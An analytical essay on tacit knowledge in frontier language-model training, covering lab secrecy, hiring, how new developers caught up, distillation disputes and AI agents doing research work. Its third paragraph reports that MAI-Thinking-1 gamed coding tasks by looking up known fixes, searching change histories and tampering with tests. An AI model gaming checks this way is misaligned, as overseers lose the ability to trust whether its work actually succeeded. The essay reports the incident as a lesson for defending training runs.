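Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. It includes the failures, such as a run the team restarted after a trillion tokens. In the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall explains that such accounts are needed because most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

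The playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing" discipline and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Both claims can be true because a newcomer can start from a design that already works. Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's. A team that copies the code and settings of a proven design benefits from what others learned in thousands of experiments, even if nobody has told it what those experiments were or what they showed.

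Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives more detail about a large run. According to Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, the report describes how the model cheated on coding problems taken from real projects. The model looked up the original fix online, searched for it in the project's change history, and tampered with the tests. A team that reads this can block all three routes before starting its own run.

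An essay on the report, *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1*, nevertheless warns that "knowing all the details doesn't mean you can build the same thing", and compares the report to a professional climber's training log. Its best evidence is that when Microsoft AI changed its architecture, the fourth version used only 16% of the chips' theoretical capacity, down from 22%, and it took more than twenty optimisations to get back to 20%. But the essay describes no outsider who tried to build the same thing and failed. The optimisations are also mostly code, which one company could give another in a file. Copying the model would require thousands of chips and a private crawl of more than a trillion web pages, so a failed attempt might reveal little about tacit knowledge.

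*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the stages after pretraining for Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters. It reports that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what leading companies use, and that there is little good public data for it. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) attributes the lack of data to a difference in what each stage needs. Pretraining uses documents, which people had been putting online for decades, but the later stages need tasks for the model to attempt, and nobody had built up a public stock of those.

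This gap is mostly unpublished knowledge, because companies could release both the software and the tasks. The gap also includes some judgment. Feuer compares the work to a hedge maze. The team made over 100 versions of Snowball, and most of the checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks.

By Marin's own estimate, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This lag may not reflect a lack of know-how, because Snowball ranked first when the team adjusted the scores for how much computation each model had used. However, its lead over the second model was too small to be reliable, and Feuer calls the adjustment method immature.

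### Why companies stopped publishing

Leading developers used to describe their methods regularly, but according to Arize, such methods became trade secrets around the time of GPT-4, in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the model's size, architecture, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Two years later, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* listed the same kinds of detail as undisclosed for GPT-4.5. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, considers this secrecy a reversal of the sharing of data, code and benchmarks that had made machine learning advance quickly.

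Models that anyone can download also often come without a full record of how they were made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

Secrecy is some evidence that written knowledge is valuable, since a company has little reason to hide a document that would not help its rivals, though it may also fear a copyright suit or misuse. Publishing can also be profitable. Microsoft sells a service that adapts its models to customers' private data, and Arize argues that a detailed account of clean, licensed training data helps sell that service.

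Trade-secret cases also concern things that people can copy. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before he joined OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such cases cannot show how much know-how is tacit, because the law usually lets employees take their general skill and experience, such as a feel for loss curves, to a new job.

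### What does very high pay buy?

In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. If written secrets were all that mattered, a company might need only one well-informed recruit from each rival, whose value would fall as the secrets went out of date. If tacit skill mattered most, the company would pay for people who had worked on many large runs, preferably whole teams. If it wanted talent, it would also bid for young researchers with little experience of large runs and no secrets to bring.

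At least one large offer fits the last description best. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. He had led work on Molmo, a family of models whose weights and data Ai2 had released. Meta could read about that work for free, so it was probably paying for what he might do next. It may also have valued his practical experience, since we can't tell talent from tacit skill by looking at the offer alone. For recruits from secretive companies, all three explanations are possible.

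The size of the offers is weak evidence for which explanation is right. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing and one researcher makes that spending 10% more productive, she is worth $100 million a year, whether she does it with a secret, practised judgement or a new idea.

### Retraining GPT-4 with ten people

Altman asked the GPT-4.5 team in an interview how few OpenAI employees could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten. According to Deciphr AI's notes of the team's remarks, GPT-4.5 itself took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort.

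The drop suggests that much of what the company had learned was built into its code and tools. Paino's colleague Daniel Selsam added that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do, which also helped the countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States.

But Paino was talking about people *from OpenAI*, who would bring years of experience with them. A stricter test would be to give OpenAI's code and documents to ten competent outsiders. Marin comes closer to that, since its ten full-time staff pretrained a model in 2026 with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. But they had built much of the software themselves, and some of them had trained large models before.

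The tools also suit the scale they were built for. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and systems as GPT-4. The team began planning a year ahead and still launched with unresolved problems. Deciphr AI quotes them as saying they were at times "reading tea leaves" to decide whether the run was healthy. A training run that ten people can repeat may have needed hundreds the first time.

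### Sorting the know-how

The table sorts ten items by Collins's five kinds of knowledge: what people conceal or leave out, what they overlook (mismatched salience), what they have to show (ostensive), what they use without realising it matters (unrecognised), and what they use without knowing how (uncognised).

| Know-how | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of datasets behind MAI-Thinking-1 | Concealed | Microsoft AI withholds it, partly for competitive reasons |
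| Good practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Concealed | Companies build or buy them and rarely share them |
| Dead ends and restarted runs | Concealed | Papers usually leave them out |
| Counting how often each expert is busy over the whole batch | Mismatched salience | Others compared formulas for balancing the experts, but Microsoft AI found that the way of counting mattered much more |
| Using QK-Norm in a 32-billion-parameter model | Mismatched salience | Papers recommended it, but Marin gave more weight to its own stable runs |
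| The effect of a long warm-up on a scaling law | Unrecognised | Kaplan's team did not know that its warm-up changed the result |
| The true size of RegMix's small models | Unrecognised | The code used larger models than the paper described, apparently without anyone noticing that this mattered |
| Judging whether a loss spike will pass | Ostensive | People learn from many examples and struggle to describe what reassures them |
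| Telling good web pages from bad ones | Ostensive | People can label examples more easily than they can state a rule |
| Having a hunch about which idea to test | Uncognised, perhaps | Researchers often cannot say where a hunch came from |

Someone could put any of the first seven items into a sentence or a file, and people have already done so for four of them. The web pages are a mixed case. According to Arize, Microsoft AI had software rewrite a judging model's instructions until the model's scores best matched people's labels on about 2,000 examples. The software was in effect searching for words to express what the labellers knew.

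Marin's observers disagreed about the same loss curves, so the table's entry on loss spikes may partly reflect confidence without real skill. That leaves hunches as the best candidate for knowledge that people cannot put into words.

A different set of ten items would give different proportions. Any table built from public sources also undercounts tacit knowledge, because it can include only what someone has already noticed.

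### Does the boundary keep moving?

If know-how stops being tacit once people write it down, "tacit" may only mean "not written down yet", and the amount of know-how that is tacit will keep changing. Collins (2001) accepts much of this. He expected experiments to go continually through a stage when nobody fully understands them and people can teach certain skills only tacitly. Some procedures then become routine because people work together until they find obvious what they once did not.

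The question does have an answer for a particular task at a particular date. For a model like Marin's of 2025, the tacit part has shrunk quickly. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, admits that the team simply guessed the settings for the 32-billion-parameter run. By 2026 Marin had fitted a formula for the learning rate of the parts it trained with Adam:

learning rate = 0.0876 × tokens^−0.346 × width^−0.345 × √(tokens per batch)

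This gives about 0.00076 for the new model, which has a width of 6,144 and trains on 18 trillion tokens in batches of 46.1 million. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team chose its data in a similar way, by fitting a regression to just over 1,000 small runs to decide how often to sample each of 200 groups of documents.

Hall wanted to replace "improvisation and heroics" with science and infrastructure. He then missed the preparations for the run because he was on holiday and then ill for weeks, but the project hardly slowed down. Evidently he was not the only one with the necessary know-how, though he gives much of the credit for the smooth run to one colleague, Larry Dial, who led the design of the model.

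The largest and newest runs keep producing new unwritten knowledge. Dial (2026) writes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that he worried most about problems nobody had thought of. In the month before launch, he used the new chips as much as possible and looked through plots by hand without searching for anything in particular. In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, a calculation split across several chips went wrong and the size of the output layer's weights collapsed. In a small test model, raising one learning rate by 20% increased the largest gradient spike from six times the typical gradient to about 60 times.

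Dial also tried leaving out z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large, and the loss diverged in long runs. An earlier entry in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* had recommended z-loss for a similar problem in the 8-billion-parameter model. Marin's public records now include all three problems and their fixes, and a team that starts from Marin's code can benefit from the fixes without having seen the plots.

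## How quickly have new developers learned to train frontier models?

Since 2023, several companies with little or no record in large language models have come close to the leaders within one to three years. Their speed suggests that the know-how is not very hard to acquire, but the strength of this evidence depends on what each company started with.

### Six companies and their timelines

The dates below come mainly from the companies' own announcements. "Near the frontier" refers to the first model that a company could plausibly compare with the best public models of its day. The last column shows the number of months from the start of work to that model.

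| Developer | Work began | First large language model | Near the frontier | Measure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | Second to GPT-4 among models sold through an API, on a knowledge test (Mistral's figures) | 10 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | R1, January 2025 | Level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding (DeepSeek's figures) | 18 |
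| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | First on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers | 23 |
| Amazon | By August 2022 | AlexaTM 20B, August 2022 | Nova Pro, December 2024 | About level with GPT-4o on most of the tests Amazon chose | 28 or more |
| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | MAI-Thinking-1, by August 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test (Microsoft's figures) | Up to 29 |
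| Moonshot | March 2023 | The model behind the Kimi chatbot, October 2023 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Ahead of GPT-5 on a hard exam taken with search tools (Moonshot's figures) | 32 |

Some of these measures are more demanding than others. Mistral came second to a model that was already eleven months old. Amazon matched GPT-4o on tests Amazon chose itself, after OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. Only xAI's result comes from outside the company, and it is based on website votes, which partly reflect the style of the answers.

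Getting near the frontier once is also easier than staying there. Among developers that release their weights, Moonshot has stayed closest. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts it first among open-weight models on an independent index in early December. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a fast, low-cost model, on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon has more money and chips than Moonshot, so those resources alone do not explain why Moonshot's model is ahead.

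### People who had done it before

Several of these new companies were founded by people with experience at established AI labs. Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch is third author on the Chinchilla paper, and his two co-founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model. xAI's founding team came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and included Greg Yang, first author on the paper that introduced muP. Microsoft AI began when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, arrived from the start-up Inflection with most of its staff. Inflection had just released a model it said came close to GPT-4.

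Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had co-written two well-known papers on language models while working with researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University. Amazon already had speech and language researchers from years of work on Alexa. It hired the leaders of the start-up Adept in June 2024, probably too late to have much effect on Nova Pro.

Yi Tay left Google in 2023 to co-found the start-up Reka. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (March 2024), he reported that his intuition carried over well. A large company would test its choices on models of, say, 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters before training one with 300 billion. Reka couldn't afford that, so it changed many things at once and relied on "gut feeling and instinct". It reached a strong 21-billion-parameter model after very few small trial runs. According to Tay, this was possible because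 he and his colleagues already knew roughly which settings would work well, so they had far fewer to try.

At Reka, Tay worked without Google's machines and software. He recalls that someone at Google once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed. Some of the clusters Reka rented failed every few hours. Others saved files so slowly that checkpoints timed out, and some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints. Nobody could tell in advance how good a cluster would be. Reka had to build its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and install its own file system. Tay also had to learn PyTorch, because Google's training code had little support outside the company and colleagues who had not worked there found it hard to use.

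So Tay kept the part of his know-how that was hardest to write down when he moved, but left much of the codified part behind. The reverse happened with the TEA laser, where papers spread easily but the skill was hard to pass on.

Tay writes in a later post, *Returning to Google DeepMind*, that Reka's technical team had fewer than 15 people and that its total funding was a little over $100 million. In May 2024 its largest model ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena. Tay is a founder recalling a project that went well, and he grants that the untested bets "fortunately turned out well". A team with equally good instincts but worse luck would have had less reason to write about its experience. Tay returned to Google after a year and a half, and Reka's models have since fallen well behind the leaders.

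### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a company can manage without many such hires. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses a public catalogue of research papers to trace the careers of 201 of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of those 201, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one, 31 of them for just one year. The institutions were mostly universities and research institutes, not companies.

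The same researchers' June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations were known, 145 had purely Chinese careers, almost the same share as before, and 80 had an American affiliation. Of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, 10 had never been affiliated with an institution outside China.

A catalogue of papers is an imperfect guide to who has trained large models. It misses jobs that led to no publication. It probably confuses some people with namesakes, since the 2025 list of current employers includes a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. A researcher who trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having a purely Chinese career. Even so, the catalogue would probably have shown a large group of former OpenAI or Google staff if there had been one.

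DeepSeek's researchers were not beginners, though. Their median citation count was 249, not far below the 338 for the people listed on OpenAI's o1 report. They also had public designs to start from, and DeepSeek says its first model largely followed Llama's design. The company's parent, a hedge fund, had already built and run a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

They then practised on a series of larger runs. The table uses the sizes DeepSeek published, with computation estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

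| Model | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ |
| V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek learned quickly, making three major training runs in 13 months. None was a huge leap from the last, and V3 used only about four times as much computation as the first model. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during V3's pretraining.

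xAI moved up in scale much faster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million. DeepSeek gave a figure of about $6 million for V3's final run, which leaves out the experiments before it. A company with xAI's budget can make up for some inefficiency by using more chips, so its rapid entry is weaker evidence of skill.

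### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A newcomer can also save a lot of effort by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In DeepSeek's R1 report, reinforcement learning alone took Qwen2.5-32B to 47% on the 2024 AIME. When the team instead trained the same model to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 73%, with no reinforcement learning of its own.

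American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

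The US government then made accusations too. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September, the FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese companies. The agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026), and they call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy (quoted in SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

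*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who answered Kratsios by joking that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, the time the employee counted between the launches of Anthropic's Fable 5 and K3. It also quotes outside experts who objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Fable 5 actually launched on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks would be very little time to prepare and pretrain a new model, but Moonshot could have trained a nearly finished model on Fable's answers, since Ai2's later-stage runs for Tülu 3 took only days.

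China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In an earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

In September, Anthropic further alleged that over ten days Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, shown customers the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Moonshot declined to comment. If the allegation is true, some of the ability that users attributed to Kimi was Claude's.

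Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in concluding that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. But its figures are specific and large enough to matter. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are over four times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own distillation experiment.

However, developers can learn only a limited amount from distillation. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of Claude's output would be less than 0.1% of its training data. Those tokens could supply good reasoning to imitate, or practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would save a team much of the work of designing rewards. But engineers don't learn from any of this how to keep a run stable or find a faulty chip. Distillation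 therefore mainly replaces the know-how of the later stages, where public data is scarcest. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios added in April that abilities acquired this way may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation.

*Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) states that Microsoft AI trained the model without distilling anyone else's, on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". So distillation isn't necessary, at least for a company with thousands of the newest chips. But Microsoft AI may also have learned from OpenAI, because a 2025 agreement gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models. Outsiders do not know how far Microsoft AI drew on them.

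### Experienced teams that stumbled

Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests that an experienced developer can fail at a task it has done before, so know-how is not simply something a company has or lacks. Meta trained a successful 405-billion-parameter model in 2024. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters. A version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation came second on Chatbot Arena, but the version that people could download ranked 32nd. Meta never released Behemoth, which Epoch AI cites as a model trained with an unusually large amount of computation that did not clearly outperform its best rivals.

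Meta has not published a full account of what went wrong. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported several causes in July 2025:

- Behemoth used chunked attention, which divides text into blocks and lets a token in some layers look only at its own block. This saves computation but may have made it harder to follow long reasoning across blocks.
- The team changed how the router assigned tokens to experts partway through the run.
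- Meta also switched to web pages from its own crawler during the run and had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates.
- Researchers disagreed about which experimental ideas should go into the full run, and nobody settled the matter firmly.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, and no one has tested the suspected mistakes by retraining the model with each one removed. If the reports are right, the team mainly lacked judgment about which changes were safe to make at full scale. Staff losses may have contributed. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people credited on the first Llama paper had left, several of them for Mistral, though far more people had worked on Llama 3. Meta then rebuilt its team with very expensive hires. By August 2026, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) rated Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 above Google's newest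 Gemini model at the time.

OpenAI's case is more disputed. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) claimed in *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis article, that since GPT-4o in May 2024 OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model "that was broadly deployed". The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support this claim, because we would expect them if OpenAI had built all three on much the same pretrained model.

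GPT-4.5 is the obvious counterexample, since it was a larger run that finished and reached the lower loss its developers wanted. The claim can be defended only because OpenAI released the model as a preview and soon withdrew it from developers, and it may have done so more because the model was expensive to run than because training had failed.

Epoch AI attributes the gap to OpenAI's choice, under pressure from competitors, to improve a smaller model instead of repeating the work on a larger one. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods for training reasoning models let a developer get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with the same $2 million on later training. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI had hoped for more from it.

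Both explanations may be partly right. Kan and colleagues reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had "overcome their pre-training issues", which fits the sharp fall in its loss that year. They cite no source for the claim that there were issues, and their judgments of laboratories can be wrong. In the same article, they gave Google no chance of returning to the frontier, but Gemini 4 is now among the strongest public models. The loss record does establish that a leading developer went nearly two years without a pretraining advance that it kept in wide use, and then made up ground quickly.

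### How low is the barrier?

The six companies are a biased sample that makes entry look easier than it was, because they are the ones people still write about. Inflection and Adept lost their leaders to larger companies in 2024. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that had released well-regarded models, stopped training the largest models in early 2025.

But these companies seem to have failed for reasons other than an inability to learn to train models. Inflection had come close to GPT-4 by its own measure, but then needed more money and customers than it had. Microsoft later drew on Inflection's know-how to start Microsoft AI. Failures like these show that frontier training is expensive, but they are weak evidence about how hard the skill is to learn.

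The hiring matters more, because for xAI, Mistral and Microsoft AI the table counts time from when experienced people changed employers. It therefore measures how quickly they could rebuild what they had left behind. Tay's account suggests this can take less than a year, but it doesn't show how long those people had needed to acquire their judgment.

DeepSeek's 18 months are the better estimate of learning time, since few of its researchers seem to have come from leading American laboratories. Even that figure is for able researchers who had thousands of chips, could copy published designs, and were attempting something others had already shown to be possible. They may also have had some help from other companies' models. However, Anthropic's evidence against DeepSeek comes from after R1, and the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted are far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek made for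 itself.

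## How well do AI agents do this work now?

AI agents now do part of every job described so far. Some of the evidence on how well they do it comes from companies that use them, where the work is real but success is hard to judge. The rest comes from public tests, where success is easier to measure but the agent has a deadline, a handful of GPUs at most, and a model far smaller than those at the frontier.

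### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September 2026 OpenAI analysed how its own researchers use coding agents. It sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

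The company then had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November report used an updated method to estimate how often agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

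| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model. One likely reason is that much of monitoring is already codified in alarms, thresholds and comparisons with smaller runs, while serving code has to be correct and fast on particular chips. The weakness matters for training too, because RL depends on such software.

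The 79% may overstate the agents' ability. Most hours of most runs are uneventful, so a monitor can often be right by reporting that nothing is wrong, even if it misses the rare, costly problems.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. If they learned which tasks agents do well and handed over more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. The September analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the work that takes the most judgment.

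The measurement of the fall in requests for human help, described earlier, doesn't depend on a classifier, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the missing questions have gone. Researchers also say they value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the trade was hypothetical.

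The same researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In an outside assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic blacked out much of the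 evidence that METR found most informative.

### Problems that cost OpenAI a day

OpenAI also has a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which consists of 20 research and engineering problems that the company ran into itself, rather than tasks chosen to suit the agent. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and records of the affected run and has to explain what went wrong. For instance, a subtle bug might have caused an odd training curve or an unexplained drop in performance.

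GPT-5 solved about 2% of the problems, according to the safety report OpenAI published with it in August 2025. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the figure is a baseline rather than a measure of today's agents. Like the published bug hunts, the test contains only problems that held up experts. If an agent with a true success rate of 50% tried each of the 20 problems once, its score would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

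Agents do much better at ordinary repairs. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. But a broken pipeline is usually easy to notice. With silent bugs, like the ones that took up days of ByteDance engineers' time, someone has to suspect a problem before they can delegate it to an agent.

### Can an agent tune better than a search program?

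In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. It lets an agent change anything in one file of training code, including the architecture and the optimizer. The agent tests each change with a five-minute training run. It keeps the change if the loss on held-out text improves, and otherwise reverts it and tries something else.

Karpathy left the agent working for about two days on nanochat, a small language-model project that he had tuned by hand. He reported that it found about 20 improvements, which also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Several corrected his own oversights. His version of QK-Norm, the method that had stopped Marin's loss spikes, lacked a multiplier, so the model spread its attention too thinly. He had also forgotten to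 apply regularisation, which discourages large weights, to one group of parameters.

The agent found these things in code that an expert had looked at many times without noticing them. It could try hundreds of changes that he would have thought not worth the trouble, so it didn't need better instincts than his.

Much simpler programs, such as CMA-ES and TPE, can also try hundreds of settings, without any knowledge of neural networks. CMA-ES draws settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that worked best. TPE divides past trials into good and bad, and next tries settings that are more typical of the good ones. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the autoresearch agent's edits behaved like hyperparameter search and gave worse results than either program.

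When the hyperparameters to tune are already known, what an agent has learned from reading about machine learning seems to help less than a well-designed search. But the search can't identify which hyperparameters are missing. CMA-ES could have tuned the missing multiplier in Karpathy's code only after a person or an agent had thought of adding one.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, divided the search among several agents. Each had a specialty, such as architecture, data or the optimizer, and could read a shared record of the others' trials and results. People set up the tasks but did not choose, edit or repair any trial during the search.

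| Task | Start | Best result | Trials | Trials that set a new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the loss of a language model of at most 16 MB, trained for ten minutes on eight GPUs | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| Raise the benchmark score of a small nanochat model within a fixed time | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy faster | 26.4 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 97 | 4 |

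The starting point in the first row was already the best public entry in a competition, which may be why 900 trials improved it by less than 1%. The large gain on nanochat came partly from using the hardware more efficiently. One agent found that attention was running on slow code and switched it to a faster implementation, and later trials used the time saved to train on more text. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the agents combined known techniques and did not invent anything as new as the transformer was.

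The agents did much better when they could use a shared written record of earlier trials, including the failed ones. Over 200 trials on the first task, ten specialists improved the loss by 0.73%, ten agents without specialties by 0.60%, and a single agent by 0.52%. Without the shared record, the improvement was only 0.33%.

Most of the trials in these searches adjusted an existing method. Chi and colleagues tested whether agents can improve the method itself. They gave agents ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm to improve in four hours on one GPU. The agents could test ideas with a quick measurement. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with an evaluation the agents could not run.

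On the paper's scale, 0.1 is the original algorithm's score and 1.0 is the theoretical best. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and all 290 attempts averaged 0.166. The scale is harsh because 1.0 is often unreachable. For one project, it would require predicting every token of ordinary text with certainty. But in 124 attempts the agent left the project worse than it had found it, and that count doesn't depend on where the top of the scale is.

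Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like hyperparameters and training length without changing how the model learns. They averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the learning rule, the training signal or the data, and averaged 0.226. Part of that difference may be because stronger systems were more likely to make deeper changes. Giving the agents more time to reason raised the share of deeper changes from 8% to 64%.

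### Ten hours to train a useful model

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests how well agents can do this. In each run, an agent had ten hours on one GPU, with internet access, to improve a base model's score on one benchmark. It received no starter code or training data, and had to find data, write the training program, choose the settings and submit a trained model. The test covered seven benchmarks and four base models with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters.

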